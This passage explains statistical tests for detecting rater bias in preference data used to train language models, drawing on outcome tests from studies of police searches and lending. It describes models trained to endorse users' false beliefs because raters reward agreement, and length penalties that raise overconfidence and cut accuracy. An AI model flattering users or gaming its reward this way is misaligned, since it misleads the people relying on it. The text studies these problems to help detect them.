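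Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking the top ten traits from each method on each dataset. After controlling for length, 43 of the autoencoder's 50 traits were statistically significant predictors of choices, compared with 28 of the 50 written principles. The principles tended to be broader, and none captured the votes against refusals.

### Screening hundreds of traits

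Testing many traits produces false positives. If raters care about none of 400 candidate traits, about 20 will still appear to matter at the usual 5% significance level. The standard safeguard is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here, that lowers it to 0.0125%.

Correcting for multiple tests makes small biases hard to find. With 1,000 pairs, a trait tested alone needs a win rate of about 53.1% to be significant. If 400 traits are tested, each needs 56.1%, and a trait whose true win rate is 53% would reach that level only about 3% of the time. Testing in two stages is more efficient. An analyst can screen the 400 traits on a small sample with a lenient threshold, then test the ten with the strongest results on 13,000 new pairs, where a win rate of 51.2% is significant even after correcting for ten tests.

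The second stage has to use new pairs, because a trait that looked strong by luck will look strong again on the same pairs. Findeis and colleagues drew their candidate rules from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, so a third dataset, AlpacaEval, offered a fresh test. The rule about lists matched 73% of about 80 relevant choices in AlpacaEval, which would be significant even after correcting for 400 tests. The rule about excessive length matched 52% of about 520, which could easily be chance.

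Traits also overlap. Long responses tend to have more headings, lists and examples, so several significant results may reflect a single preference. The correction only protects against results that are due to chance. A trait that wins because it tends to accompany good answers will pass any significance threshold once there are enough labels.

### Splitting a gap into two parts

Labor economists often go beyond the regression and divide a gap into an explained and an unexplained part. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published the method in 1955, and the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately applied it to wages in 1973. If men earn more than women and also have more years of experience, the explained part is the difference in experience multiplied by how much each year of experience adds to pay. The unexplained part is the difference in pay between men and women with the same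 experience.

In a mixed pair the two win rates always add up to 100%, so the split is easier to follow if raters compare every response with a common rival, such as an older model's answer. Suppose they do, and the results are these:

| | Endorsing responses | Disputing responses |
|---|---|---|
| Share that are long | 40% | 70% |
| Win rate of long responses | 66% | 60% |
| Win rate of short responses | 46% | 40% |
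| Overall win rate | 54% | 54% |

There is no overall gap to explain. But fewer of the endorsing responses are long, and length is worth 20 points, so length alone should put them behind:

explained part = (0.40 − 0.70) × (60 − 40) = −6 points

Among responses of similar length, however, endorsing ones win 6 points more often:

unexplained part = 0.40 × (66 − 60) + 0.60 × (46 − 40) = +6 points

The two parts cancel out. Their sizes can also depend on an arbitrary choice. If length were worth 30 points for endorsing responses and 20 for disputing ones, the explained part would be −9 or −6, depending on which figure the analyst used.

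The 6 unexplained points are not a measure of the raters' bias alone, because they include the effect of everything the analyst did not record, such as how often the endorsing responses were correct. The explained part may also reflect bias. It arises because raters reward length, which is itself a bias if length adds nothing to a response.

### Leaving out quality

When an analyst leaves out something that raters rightly care about, a harmless trait can appear to be favored. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Take 1,000 pairs, each with a longer and a shorter response. In 600 pairs only the longer response is correct, in 200 only the shorter one is, and in the remaining 200 both are. The raters don't care about length. They pick the correct response 80% of the time and choose at random when both are correct. The longer response therefore wins

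600 × 0.8 + 200 × 0.2 + 200 × 0.5 = 620 pairs

or 62%. A regression on length alone would report a clear preference for long responses. If the analyst adds correctness, the lean toward length falls to zero.

This remedy fails when length and quality almost always rise together. *JudgmentBench* (2026) asked people to compare outputs that its researchers had generated at different levels of quality. The better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, and people chose it 66.9% of the time. They may have been responding to quality, length or both. The researchers had raters return to judge some of the pairs again with the lengths reversed, but rewriting an output to a new length can also change its quality. The researchers concluded that their analysis could not separate the effects of quality and length.

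The large penalty for mentioning sustainability in Community Alignment probably has the same cause. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. One user had asked what to wear to a formal event and received advice about renting clothes to help the environment. The raters were penalizing irrelevance, which the regression had not measured. Dislike of the subject is an unlikely explanation, since most of the raters described themselves as politically center or left. A reward model could still learn to penalize responses that mention sustainability, even on prompts where it is relevant.

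The method would have similar trouble with agreement. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, partly because their numerical representations of text are unlikely to record whether a statement is true. The standard version also represents only the responses, not the prompt. It could detect that raters prefer responses that say "you're basically right", but not whether they prefer them more than they should.

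*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) measures correctness indirectly. It has a language model judge which response in each pair shows more of a given trait, then compares those judgements with people's choices. On 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, people favored responses that were more verbose, better formatted and more factually correct. Because the tool scores each trait separately, these results do not show how strongly people would favor the more verbose of two equally correct responses. In another dataset, expert raters favored verbose responses somewhat less than non-experts did (about 0.31 versus 0.37, where 0 means no relation). This would fit the idea that people rely more on length when they find quality hard to judge, though the difference is small.

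### Controlling for the bias itself

Adding every available control creates the opposite problem. Suppose an employer requires a high-school diploma for a job in which diplomas do not predict performance, and Black applicants are less likely to have one. A regression that controls for diplomas will find no racial disparity, because controlling for diplomas treats them as a legitimate qualification. The legal scholar Ian Ayres called this included-variable bias.

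Raters' own assessments can have the same effect. Take another 1,000 pairs, in which the longer response is the better one exactly half the time. The raters also mark which response is more thorough. They give the mark to the longer response in 80% of pairs, mostly because it is longer, and the mark does not predict which response is better. They then pick the response they marked 70% of the time. The longer response wins

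0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

or 62% of the pairs. If the analyst controls for the thoroughness mark, the lean toward length falls to zero, just as it did when the control was correctness. This time the raters really are biased, and the control has hidden it.

Controlling for length can also hide a bias. If headings make responses longer and raters reward length for no good reason, a regression that controls for length will omit part of the unwarranted advantage of headings. Movva and colleagues treat their length control as optional. When they include it, their estimates measure what else raters like after accounting for length, but not whether the preference for length was justified.

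Jung and colleagues propose controlling for the available variables only to the extent that they predict the outcome the decision maker is supposed to care about. For a frisk, that outcome is finding a weapon. They used everything officers had recorded before the frisk to estimate each pedestrian's chance of carrying a weapon, then compared frisk rates across races with this estimated risk as the only control.

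The choice of controls changed the results considerably. In a regression that controlled for nearly all the recorded variables, Black and Hispanic pedestrians had about 1.2 times the odds of being frisked that white pedestrians had. With risk as the only control, the figure was about 2. This was higher than the 1.7 found without any controls, because the white people officers stopped were more likely to be armed. Many of the extra controls, such as an officer's report of "furtive movements", were related to race but predicted weapons poorly. In simulated data in which officers ignored race but relied on such cues, the regression with all the controls showed almost no disparity, although the odds of a frisk differed by a factor of 1.6 or 1.7 between equally risky pedestrians of different races. Controlling only for risk therefore measures unjustified differences in treatment, whether or not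 anyone intended them.

To adapt the method to ratings, a developer could first establish the better response in a sample of pairs, by checking facts or asking experts, and train a model to use everything on record to predict each response's chance of being better. The developer would then regress the raters' choices on only the trait and this predicted chance. In the example where raters cared only about correctness, the lean toward length would vanish, because correctness predicts which response is better. In the example with the thoroughness mark, the predicted chance would be 50% for every pair, so the full 62% would remain.

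The results depend on how good the prediction is. Officers may notice signs of danger that they do not write down, and raters may notice a flaw in an argument that no variable records. Jung and colleagues therefore calculated what would happen if an unrecorded factor tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. The size of the racial disparities became uncertain, but the disparities did not disappear. Officers might also have legitimate aims besides finding weapons, such as deterring crime in certain areas. Also controlling for location left the figure for Black pedestrians at about 2.0 and reduced the figure for Hispanic pedestrians from 1.9 to 1.6. But each extra control can bring back included-variable bias. For example, controlling for friendliness because raters may properly value it could hide a preference for agreement that works through a friendly tone.

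A single coefficient can also hide differences in opposite directions. Among low-risk pedestrians, officers frisked Hispanic people more often than Black people, but among high-risk pedestrians, they frisked Hispanic people less often. Raters might similarly favor agreement when a question is difficult and penalize it when the user is plainly wrong. Estimating the lean separately at several levels of predicted chance would show this.

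### Correcting one trait can strengthen another

Lamparth and colleagues show that removing a trait's influence from the reward model to correct a bias can make the tuned model worse in other respects, which they call reward bias substitution. They trained a small language model with a standard reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. As the penalty increased, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had changed neither, so the penalty was responsible. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have missed the harm.

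The earlier formula for weak tuning shows how this can happen. For a trait that varies by degree, the change in its average is β times its covariance with the score. Suppose the score gives a weight of 0.3 to length and 0.2 to confidence, both measured in standard deviations, and that longer responses are less confident because they contain more caveats, with a correlation of −0.5. Confidence then changes by

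β × (0.2 − 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.05β

If the developer removes length from the score, the change becomes 0.2β, four times as large, because the reward for length had been reducing confidence.

Removing a reward for length could also make responses that side with the user more common, since they tend to be shorter. In the experiment, however, the penalty made no significant difference to how often the model changed its answers to suit the user.

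Correcting a bias can also create the opposite one. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on correct mathematics answers written at different lengths. An older model favored the wordy versions, but some of the best recent ones penalized them. Lamparth and colleagues found a similar problem when they retested a published correction for length on five reward models. Across all prompts, the average correlation between length and score fell from 0.32 to 0.04 in absolute value. Among responses to the same prompt, however, four of the five models now favored shorter ones. The comparison within prompts matters more for tuning, because tuning raises or lowers the probabilities of competing responses to the same prompt.

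Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that strengthens another bias or goes too far. This holds even if the true quality of every test response is known. A tuned model writes new responses, which depend partly on the model the developer started from. The unchanged scores that Movva and colleagues found after reversing the LMArena labels therefore can't rule out such a side effect. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published studies of corrections and found none that reported enough evidence to rule one out.

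They recommend using the corrected reward model to tune at least two different starting models, or to select from their responses, and then measuring the responses' length, confidence and sycophancy as well as their correctness. This checks only the traits that someone has chosen to measure.

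## Comparing how often the winner deserved to win

Endorsing responses may have a high win rate only because they are often right. In his *Nobel Lecture*, Gary Becker (1993) raised a similar objection to studies of mortgage lending, which compared approval rates for Black and white applicants with similar incomes and credit records. He argued that researchers should instead ask whether banks' loans to Black borrowers are more profitable than their loans to white borrowers. A bank that discriminates will accept some barely profitable white applicants whom it would have turned down if they were Black. Its loans to Black borrowers should then earn more on average, because those borrowers had to meet a stricter standard. Economists call this comparison an outcome test.

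Suppose each group has equal numbers of applicants whose loans would earn the bank $3,000, $1,000 and $200. The bank lends to all the white applicants but lends to Black applicants only when it expects to earn at least $500. It earns an average of $2,000 per loan to Black borrowers and $1,400 per loan to white borrowers. If it treated Black applicants the same way it treats white ones, both averages would be $1,400.

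Unlike a benchmark test, this comparison doesn't require the analyst to know what the loan officer knew, because the profits reflect how well the officer chose, whatever information the officer used.

### What the test assumes

Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, set out the reasoning formally for a lender who cares about repayment. The test requires five premises:

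1. The lender is trying to achieve a particular outcome, and the analyst measures that same outcome. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2023), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, add that the analyst must first specify what an unbiased lender would aim for and should know.
2. The lender correctly estimates each applicant's chance of repaying, R = P(Y = 1 | X). Y is 1 if the applicant repays, and X is everything the lender knows, including the applicant's group.
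3. The lender approves an applicant from group g if R ≥ t(g). Bias means that the threshold t differs between groups.
4. The analyst can see how the approved loans turned out.
5. If the approved applicants from one group repay more often on average, that group faced a higher threshold.

The test does not strictly require correct estimates, because Gaebler and Goel also count it as a double standard when a bank underestimates how often one group repays. Such a bank in effect sets that group a higher threshold. The test therefore cannot distinguish a distaste for a group from a mistaken belief about it.

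The premise about averages is the weak one because it can fail even when all the others hold.

### Applying the test to preference pairs

For preference data, the analyst would take mixed pairs, in which one response endorses the user's belief and the other disputes it, on questions where someone can check the belief. The analyst would then calculate how often the winning responses of each type were right. This assumes that exactly one response in each pair is right. If raters give agreement too much credit, endorsing responses will win some pairs they should have lost, and disputing responses will win only when they have a strong case. This lowers the share of endorsing winners that are right and raises the share of disputing winners that are right.

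Outcomes are easier to check in human feedback data than in lending, because checking the user's belief shows whether each response was right, including the one that lost. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

The test works well when the evidence is balanced. Suppose the endorsing response has a 20% chance of being right in 40% of pairs, a 45% chance in 10%, a 55% chance in 10% and an 80% chance in the remaining 40%. A rater who estimates these chances accurately and picks the likelier response will choose the endorsing one in half the pairs. Endorsing winners and disputing winners will then both be right 75% of the time. A second, equally accurate rater picks the endorsing response whenever it has at least a 40% chance of being right. This rater's endorsing winners are right 70% of the time and the disputing winners 80%. An analyst would correctly conclude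 that the second rater held endorsing responses to a lower standard.

### Clear-cut cases distort the averages

Now take a subject on which users are usually wrong. The endorsing response has a 10% chance of being right in 60% of pairs, a 45% chance in 10% and a 60% chance in 30%. An accurate rater with no bias picks it only in the last 30%, where it is right 60% of the time. The disputing response wins the other pairs, and the share of those wins in which it is right is

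(0.60 × 90% + 0.10 × 55%) / 0.70 = 85%

The rater applied the same 50% threshold to both responses, but an analyst who expected equal shares would see the 25-point gap and wrongly conclude that the rater favored agreement. The gap arises because most disputing winners were nearly certain to be right, while the endorsing winners had only a modest advantage. The winners' average depends on how far above the threshold they are, as well as on the threshold itself.

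Economists describe cases well above the threshold as inframarginal, and call the distortion they cause inframarginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates it with police searches. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers who search everyone with at least a 10% chance will find contraband on 75% of the white drivers they search and 50% of the Black drivers. The lower rate for Black drivers makes it look as if officers search them on weaker evidence, even though the threshold is the same for both groups.

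If the rater lowers the threshold for endorsing to 40%, the endorsing response also wins the pairs in which it has a 45% chance of being right. Endorsing winners are then right 56% of the time and disputing winners 90%. The gap grows from 25 to 34 points, but an analyst who sees only the 34-point gap cannot tell how much of it is due to bias. The evidence of bias is in the borderline pairs, where the rater chose the endorsing response although it was right only 45% of the time.

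Those pairs are easy to miss because lowering the threshold reduces the share of all picks that are right only from 77.5% to 76.5%. Even if the analyst knew that the endorsing winners an unbiased rater picks are right 60% of the time, 1,000 checked pairs would be too few to distinguish 56% from 60% reliably.

The distortion can also hide a bias or reverse its apparent direction. The table adds a subject on which users are usually right. For this subject, the endorsing response has a 95% chance of being right in 50% of the pairs, a 45% chance in 10% of the pairs, and a 35% chance in the remaining 40%.

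| Subject | Threshold for endorsing | Endorsing winners that are right | Disputing winners that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Balanced | 40% | 70% | 80% |
| Users usually wrong | 50% | 60% | 85% |
| Users usually wrong | 40% | 56% | 90% |
| Users usually right | 50% | 95% | 63% |
| Users usually right | 40% | 87% | 65% |

In the last row, the rater favors agreement, yet endorsing responses that win are right far more often than disputing responses that win. An analyst using the outcome test would conclude that the rater was too hard on agreement. On all three subjects, lowering the threshold means that the endorsing response also wins the pairs in which it has a 45% chance of being right.

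Choosing questions on which users are right exactly half the time does not solve the problem. Suppose the endorsing response has an 80% chance of being right in 40% of pairs and a 30% chance in the other 60%, so that it is right in half of all pairs. An unbiased rater will choose the endorsing response in the first group, where it is right 80% of the time, and the disputing response in the second, where it is right 70% of the time. This could happen if true beliefs are often easy to confirm but false ones sound plausible.

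Traffic stops in Raleigh, North Carolina, may be a real example of a reversed result. Police searched 4% of the Black drivers they stopped and 2% of the white drivers. They found contraband in 16% of searches of Black drivers and 13% of searches of white drivers. Taken at face value, the outcome test indicates bias against white drivers. Simoiu and colleagues instead fitted a statistical model that jointly estimates each group's search threshold and spread of risk. They estimated that officers searched Black drivers who had at least a 6% chance of carrying contraband, but searched white drivers only if the chance was at least 9%.

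They suggest that some Black drivers were obvious cases. Stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband, and such searches succeeded 52% of the time statewide. This explanation is plausible but not certain. Gaebler and Goel point out that the estimated thresholds depend on the form of the model, and the data alone cannot determine them.

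The problem also appears in research on machine learning. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), a study of algorithmic bias on LinkedIn, explains it with a hypothetical employer. The average performance of the people hired from each group depends on the employer's standard and on how qualifications vary within the group, which an outside auditor usually cannot see. An analyst of preference labels is in a similar position, because checking the facts shows which response was right but not how likely each one seemed to the rater to be right.

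### Motorists who respond to searches

*Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Knowles, Persico and Todd, 2001) gives conditions under which the simple comparison of averages is valid. In its model of police searches, motorists take the risk of a search into account, so everyone the police search is a borderline case.

In the model, a motorist who carries drugs gains u if the police do not search the car and loses j if they do. If the police search with probability γ, the expected payoff from carrying drugs is

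(1 − γ) × u − γ × j

The payoff is zero when γ = u / (u + j). A motorist who stands to gain 1 or lose 4 is therefore indifferent between carrying drugs and not when the police search 20% of such motorists. The police value each find at 1 and each search has a cost t, so a search is worthwhile only if the chance of finding drugs is at least t.

Let t be 0.3. If more than 30% of some recognizable type of motorist carried drugs, the police would search all of them, and carrying drugs would no longer be worthwhile. If fewer than 30% did, the police would search none of them, and carrying drugs would become worthwhile. In the only equilibrium, 30% carry drugs and the police search 20%. If another type could gain 2 instead of 1 from carrying drugs, the police would search 33% of that type, but 30% of that type would still carry drugs.

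The average find rate, the share of searches that turn up drugs, then equals t for each race. In this model, police are prejudiced if they act as if searching one race cost them less, and this lowers the find rate for that race. An analyst needs to know only the race of each motorist searched and the result of the search.

Knowles and colleagues applied this test to 1,590 searches that Maryland police made on Interstate 95 between January 1995 and January 1999. About 63% of the searches were of Black motorists, who made up roughly 18% of motorists on the road. Police found drugs in 34% of searches of Black motorists, 32% of searches of white motorists and 11% of searches of Hispanic motorists. The difference between Black and white motorists could easily be chance, so the researchers found no evidence of prejudice against Black motorists. They did find evidence of prejudice against Hispanic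 motorists, based on 97 searches.

The model also predicts equal find rates across any other characteristic the police can see. The rates for men and women were 32% and 36%, a difference that could again be due to chance. But the conclusion about race depends on what the police are trying to find. If they care only about large amounts of drugs, the same data suggest bias against white motorists. The state had also begun recording the searches as part of a lawsuit settlement over racial profiling on this highway, so officers may have been more careful than before.

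*Reconsidering Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Sanga, 2009) reproduced the result for Interstate 95, then added the state police's searches elsewhere in Maryland. Across all 5,306 searches from the same years, the find rate was 35% for white drivers, 29% for Black drivers and 10% for Hispanic drivers. Under the model, the lower rates for Black and Hispanic drivers are evidence of prejudice against both groups. Sanga suggests that the police may have changed their behavior on Interstate 95, the lawsuit's main focus. Some of the gap may instead reflect searches being harder in some places than others. In a larger sample running to 2006, controlling for location reduced the gap between white and Black drivers from 9.8 to 7.7 percentage points.

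### Objections to the model

*An Alternative Test of Racial Prejudice in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Anwar and Fang, 2005) points out an implausible consequence of the model. If all motorists of a given race whom the police might search are equally likely to carry drugs, nothing else an officer notices can help predict who has them. Yet police guidelines tell officers to pay attention to a driver's behavior and to anything visible in the car, and a driver hiding drugs may well look more nervous than one who is not. Once officers use such signs, some searches are clear-cut and the problem of inframarginality returns.

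Dharmapala and Ross (2003), in a paper also titled *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, question whether the police can deter everyone. Police see only a fraction of the motorists on a highway. If they see one in ten, a motorist of a certain type faces only a 10% risk of a search, even if police search everyone of that type they see. A motorist who needs a risk of 20% to be deterred will always carry drugs.

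If motorists who always carry drugs are more common in one group, equal find rates can hide a bias. Suppose the find rate is 32.5% for both races, but 20% of the Black motorists searched always carry drugs, compared with 10% of the white motorists searched. The other Black motorists must then carry drugs about 16% of the time, and the other white motorists 25% of the time. The police would be searching Black motorists on weaker evidence. Dharmapala and Ross show that the Maryland data are consistent with prejudice against Black men, no prejudice, or prejudice in the opposite direction, depending on which equilibrium applies. When they divided the searches by time of day, the results fit none of the equilibria they considered.

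The original model also treats all officers as alike. Anwar and Fang note that if white officers were prejudiced against minority motorists and minority officers against white motorists, the two biases could cancel out in the totals. Opposing biases among raters could likewise cancel out in pooled labels. In *Using Hit Rate Tests to Test for Racial Bias in Law Enforcement*, Persico and Todd later showed that the test can still be valid when officers differ in their prejudices and search costs.

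Evidence from other states conflicts on whether average and borderline searches succeed at different rates. In Florida, Anwar and Fang found that white troopers searched 0.96% of the white motorists they stopped and found contraband in 24% of those searches, while Black troopers searched 0.27% and found it in 39%. This fits the idea that troopers search the most suspicious drivers first, so that extra searches succeed less often than the average one. But Feigenberg and Miller, in *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?*, found that Texas troopers' search rates were unrelated to the share of their searches that turned up contraband. Average and borderline searches there may have similar success rates because troopers are not very good at telling who is carrying contraband, even if motorists do not respond to the risk of being searched as the model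 assumes.

Engel (2008), in *Critique of the "Outcome Test" in Racial Profiling Research*, concludes that the test's assumptions do not hold for police searches and that researchers should not use it to judge whether officers engage in racial profiling. Engel still considers it useful for showing that searches of some groups succeed less often. It is reasonable to use the test this way for preference labels too. If a low share of endorsing winners on a subject are correct, the labels on that subject contain many errors, even if the test cannot show that raters favored agreement.

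### Could training make every pair borderline?

Like the motorists, a language model in training changes its behavior in response to decisions made about it, in this case by raters. Under some conditions, this could also make average cases similar to borderline ones.

Suppose raters compare a model's answers with stored answers that always dispute the user. On a certain kind of question, users are right 30% of the time. The raters cannot check individual facts, but they know how often the model's endorsements are right. The model can tell true beliefs from false ones, and at first it endorses only the true ones. Raters therefore prefer its endorsements, and training makes endorsement more common. Since the model already endorses every true belief, the additional endorsements must be of false ones. The increase stops when only half the endorsements are right, because raters then have no reason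 to prefer them. If x is the share of false beliefs that the model endorses, this happens when

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70x) = 0.50

which gives x = 43%. If the raters accept any endorsement with at least a 40% chance of being right, x rises to 64%.

At that point, every pair with an endorsing response is borderline, and the outcome test would work. With the 50% threshold, endorsing and disputing winners would both be right half the time. With the 40% threshold, endorsing winners would be right 40% of the time and disputing winners 60%, and the whole gap would be due to bias. The model would still endorse 43% of false beliefs if the raters were unbiased, because they could not check the facts.

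Most preference datasets do not meet these conditions. The responses already exist when raters see them, and tuning on the labels changes only what the model writes later. Knowles and colleagues include an appendix on a similar case, in which motorists carry drugs at a fixed rate regardless of searches. Unprejudiced police would then search everyone above a certain level of suspicion, and the likelihood of having drugs would be equal across races only for motorists right at that level.

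Even if a developer repeatedly collects new labels as the model changes, raters would have to notice that the model's endorsements had become less reliable. Raters seldom learn whether an endorsement was right, whereas police learn the result of every search. If the raters in the example kept trusting endorsements as much as they did at first, training would push the model toward endorsing everything, and only 30% of its endorsements would be right. A penalty for moving away from the original model could also stop the process early, while endorsements were still right more often than the threshold required.

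Some subjects would never reach the balance point. If users are right about a subject 70% of the time, a model that endorses their every belief is also right 70% of the time, so raters with a 50% threshold keep preferring its endorsements. These subjects correspond to Dharmapala and Ross's motorists who always carry drugs.

An analyst can check for this kind of balance by testing whether success rates vary with anything the decision maker can see, since the model implies that they do not. In preference data, winning responses that endorse the user would have to be right about equally often on medical and historical questions, and for hesitant and confident users. If they were right 60% of the time on medicine and 85% on history, at least one of those averages would have to differ from the rater's threshold, unless the rater used different thresholds for the two subjects. The analyst would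 then need evidence from borderline pairs, which could come from comparing strict and lenient raters.

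## Combining win rates with correctness rates

A trait's win rate alone can suggest a bias that doesn't exist, and so can the share of its wins that are correct. Gaebler and Goel proved that, under a condition on the underlying probabilities, the two figures cannot both be misleading. Using their robust outcome test, researchers conclude that a bank holds a group to a higher standard only if the bank approves a smaller share of that group's applicants and the approved ones repay more often. If only one of these is true, the result is inconclusive.

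The ordinary outcome test indicated bias against white drivers in Raleigh, but the robust test is inconclusive there because police searched Black drivers more often than white drivers, and those searches succeeded at a higher rate.

### Why the two figures cannot both mislead

Suppose a bank sorts its applicants by their chance of repaying, and an analyst works out what share of the applicants at each level is Black. The condition requires this share to move in only one direction, up or down, as the chance of repaying increases. Statisticians call this the monotone likelihood ratio property, because it is equivalent to the ratio

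f₁(r) / f₀(r)

only rising or only falling, where f₁ and f₀ are the two groups' distributions of the chance r. It tends to hold when the bank finds it about equally hard to tell good risks from bad ones in both groups.

Under this condition, the group that repays more often overall also has at least as large a share of applicants above any cutoff, and its applicants above that cutoff repay at least as often. Suppose the bank sets Black applicants the same threshold as white applicants, or a lower one. If Black applicants repay more often overall, the bank will approve at least as large a share of them. If they repay less often overall, the ones it approves will repay no more often than approved white applicants. So Black applicants cannot have both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate among those approved. An analyst who sees both can conclude that the bank set Black applicants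 a higher threshold.

The condition is necessary. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, Gaebler and Goel imagine a bank that lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. The bank can tell good risks from bad more easily in one group than in the other. It lends to 38% of the first group, and 67% of those borrowers repay. It lends to 50% of the second group, and 62% of those borrowers repay. The test would wrongly indicate discrimination against the first group.

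To see how often the condition holds, Gaebler and Goel estimated people's risk in data on online loans, bail decisions, police searches and law school admissions. With small exceptions, the racial mix changed fairly steadily with risk in every dataset. They then simulated decision makers who applied many combinations of thresholds to these populations. The robust test's conclusions were nearly always correct, and it was nearly always inconclusive when the thresholds were equal. The ordinary outcome test often indicated bias against the group that the decision makers favored.

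Gaebler and Goel also applied the test to 2.8 million stops that 56 California police agencies made in 2022. Here a lower threshold means worse treatment, so a group counts as discriminated against when officers search its members more often and with less success. The test indicated discrimination against Black people by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people by 32, and nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test would have indicated bias against white people, relative to Black people, in about a third of the agencies. Gaebler and Goel count that result against the ordinary test because it conflicts with earlier research on policing. The simulations are better evidence than the California data because nobody knows the officers' true thresholds. The officers also recorded many details only when they carried out a search, so the researchers could not check the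 condition directly.

### A version for pairs

Gaebler and Goel studied decisions about one person at a time, but their theorem carries over to mixed pairs in which exactly one response is right. Let p be the chance that the endorsing response is right, given everything the rater noticed. The disputing response then has a chance of 1 − p. A rater who picks the endorsing response when p is at least t favors agreement if t is below 50%. The test for pairs is therefore:

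*If endorsing responses win more often than disputing ones, but are right less often when they win, the raters favor agreement.*

If f is the distribution of p, the disputing response's chances follow its mirror image, and the condition concerns the ratio f(r) / f(1 − r). Analysts often describe chances with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. For any beta distribution, the ratio is

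(r / (1 − r))^(a − b)

This always rises if a is larger than b, always falls if a is smaller, and stays constant if they are equal, so every beta distribution meets the condition. For two separate groups of borrowers, beta distributions are certain to meet it only if a + b is the same for both groups, which is always true for pairs.

The test can also remain valid when raters are inconsistent. Gaebler and Goel extend the theorem to decision makers whose chance of saying yes rises with quality along a logistic curve, provided they are equally sensitive to quality in both groups. In a pairwise comparison, a single choice determines which response wins and which loses, so the sensitivity is the same for both.

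For a worked case, let p follow a beta distribution with a = b = 2, which peaks at 50% and falls to zero at both ends. A rater with no bias would pick each type of response half the time, and each type would be right in 69% of its wins. Now let the rater's threshold for endorsing be 0.4. The endorsing response's share of wins is

1 − 3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.4³ = 0.648

and the share of all pairs in which it wins and is right is

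0.5 − 2 × 0.4³ + 1.5 × 0.4⁴ = 0.410

Endorsing responses thus win 65% of pairs and are right in 63% of those wins. Disputing responses win the other 35% and are right in 75% of those wins. Because endorsing responses win more often but are right in a smaller share of their wins, the test correctly indicates that the rater favors agreement. With 1,000 checked pairs, the 12-point gap in correctness would have a standard error of 3 points, small enough to rule out chance. With 200 pairs, the standard error would be nearly 7 points, and the result would be doubtful.

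The condition can also fail when raters compare pairs of responses. Suppose the endorsing response has a 20% chance of being right in 30% of pairs, a 45% chance in another 40% of pairs and a 70% chance in the last 30%. An unbiased rater picks it only in the last group, so it wins 30% of pairs and is right in 70% of those. Disputing responses win the other 70% of pairs and are right in 66% of those. Because disputing responses win more often but are right less often when they win, the test would wrongly indicate that the rater favored disagreement.

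The likelier response in each pair always disputes the user when its chance of being right is 55%, always endorses at 70%, and always disputes again at 80%. But the condition allows the balance to shift in only one direction as the evidence gets stronger. The condition would also fail on a subject where true beliefs are easy to confirm but false ones sound plausible, because the strongest evidence would then favor endorsing and weaker evidence would favor disputing.

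Without the condition, the figures in the worked case would not prove bias. An unbiased rater would produce the same figures if the endorsing response had a 63% chance of being right in 65% of pairs and a 25% chance in the rest. The condition is not needed if endorsing winners are right less than half the time. Some of them must then have had less than a 50% chance of being right, so a rater who applies a threshold consistently must have set it below 50%. Random mistakes could also cause this result on a subject where users are nearly always wrong.

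### What an inconclusive result means

An inconclusive result can mean that raters are unbiased or that their bias is too small to outweigh a difference in how often each type of response is right. The table applies the test to the three subjects from the earlier outcome test example. In every row, the rater favors agreement, with a threshold of 40%.

| Subject | Endorsing wins | Endorsing winners that are right | Disputing winners that are right | Robust test |
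|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 60% | 70% | 80% | Favors agreement |
| Users usually wrong | 40% | 56% | 90% | Inconclusive |
| Users usually right | 60% | 87% | 65% | Inconclusive |

The test detects the bias only on the balanced subject. On the subject where users are usually right, it at least avoids the ordinary outcome test's mistake of suggesting that the rater was too hard on agreement. With an unbiased rater, it would be inconclusive on all three subjects.

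Gaebler and Goel found the same weakness in their simulations, where the law school data had the largest gaps between groups and many inconclusive results. Beta distributions show roughly how large the problem is for pairwise comparisons. If users are right half the time (a = b), any threshold below 50% is detectable, given enough data. The threshold has to be below about 44% if users are right 60% of the time (a = 3, b = 2), and below about 39% if they are right two thirds of the time (a = 4, b = 2).

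An analyst should therefore look for subjects on which users happen to be right about half the time. Discarding pairs to create this balance would cause a new error. Suppose users are right 60% of the time, and an unbiased rater takes this into account. If the analyst drops a third of the pairs in which the user was right, responses that agree with the user will win 66% of the remaining pairs and be right in 62% of those wins, while winning responses that disagree will be right 73% of the time. The test would then wrongly indicate a bias towards agreement.

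*Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) applies the robust test to peer review at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. As in preference data, an analyst can assess the rejected options, because rejected papers stay public and many are later published elsewhere. The study covers 10,416 papers with scores close to the acceptance threshold, where an area chair (a senior reviewer) decides. At equal scores, papers without an author from a top-25 institution were 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less likely to be accepted.

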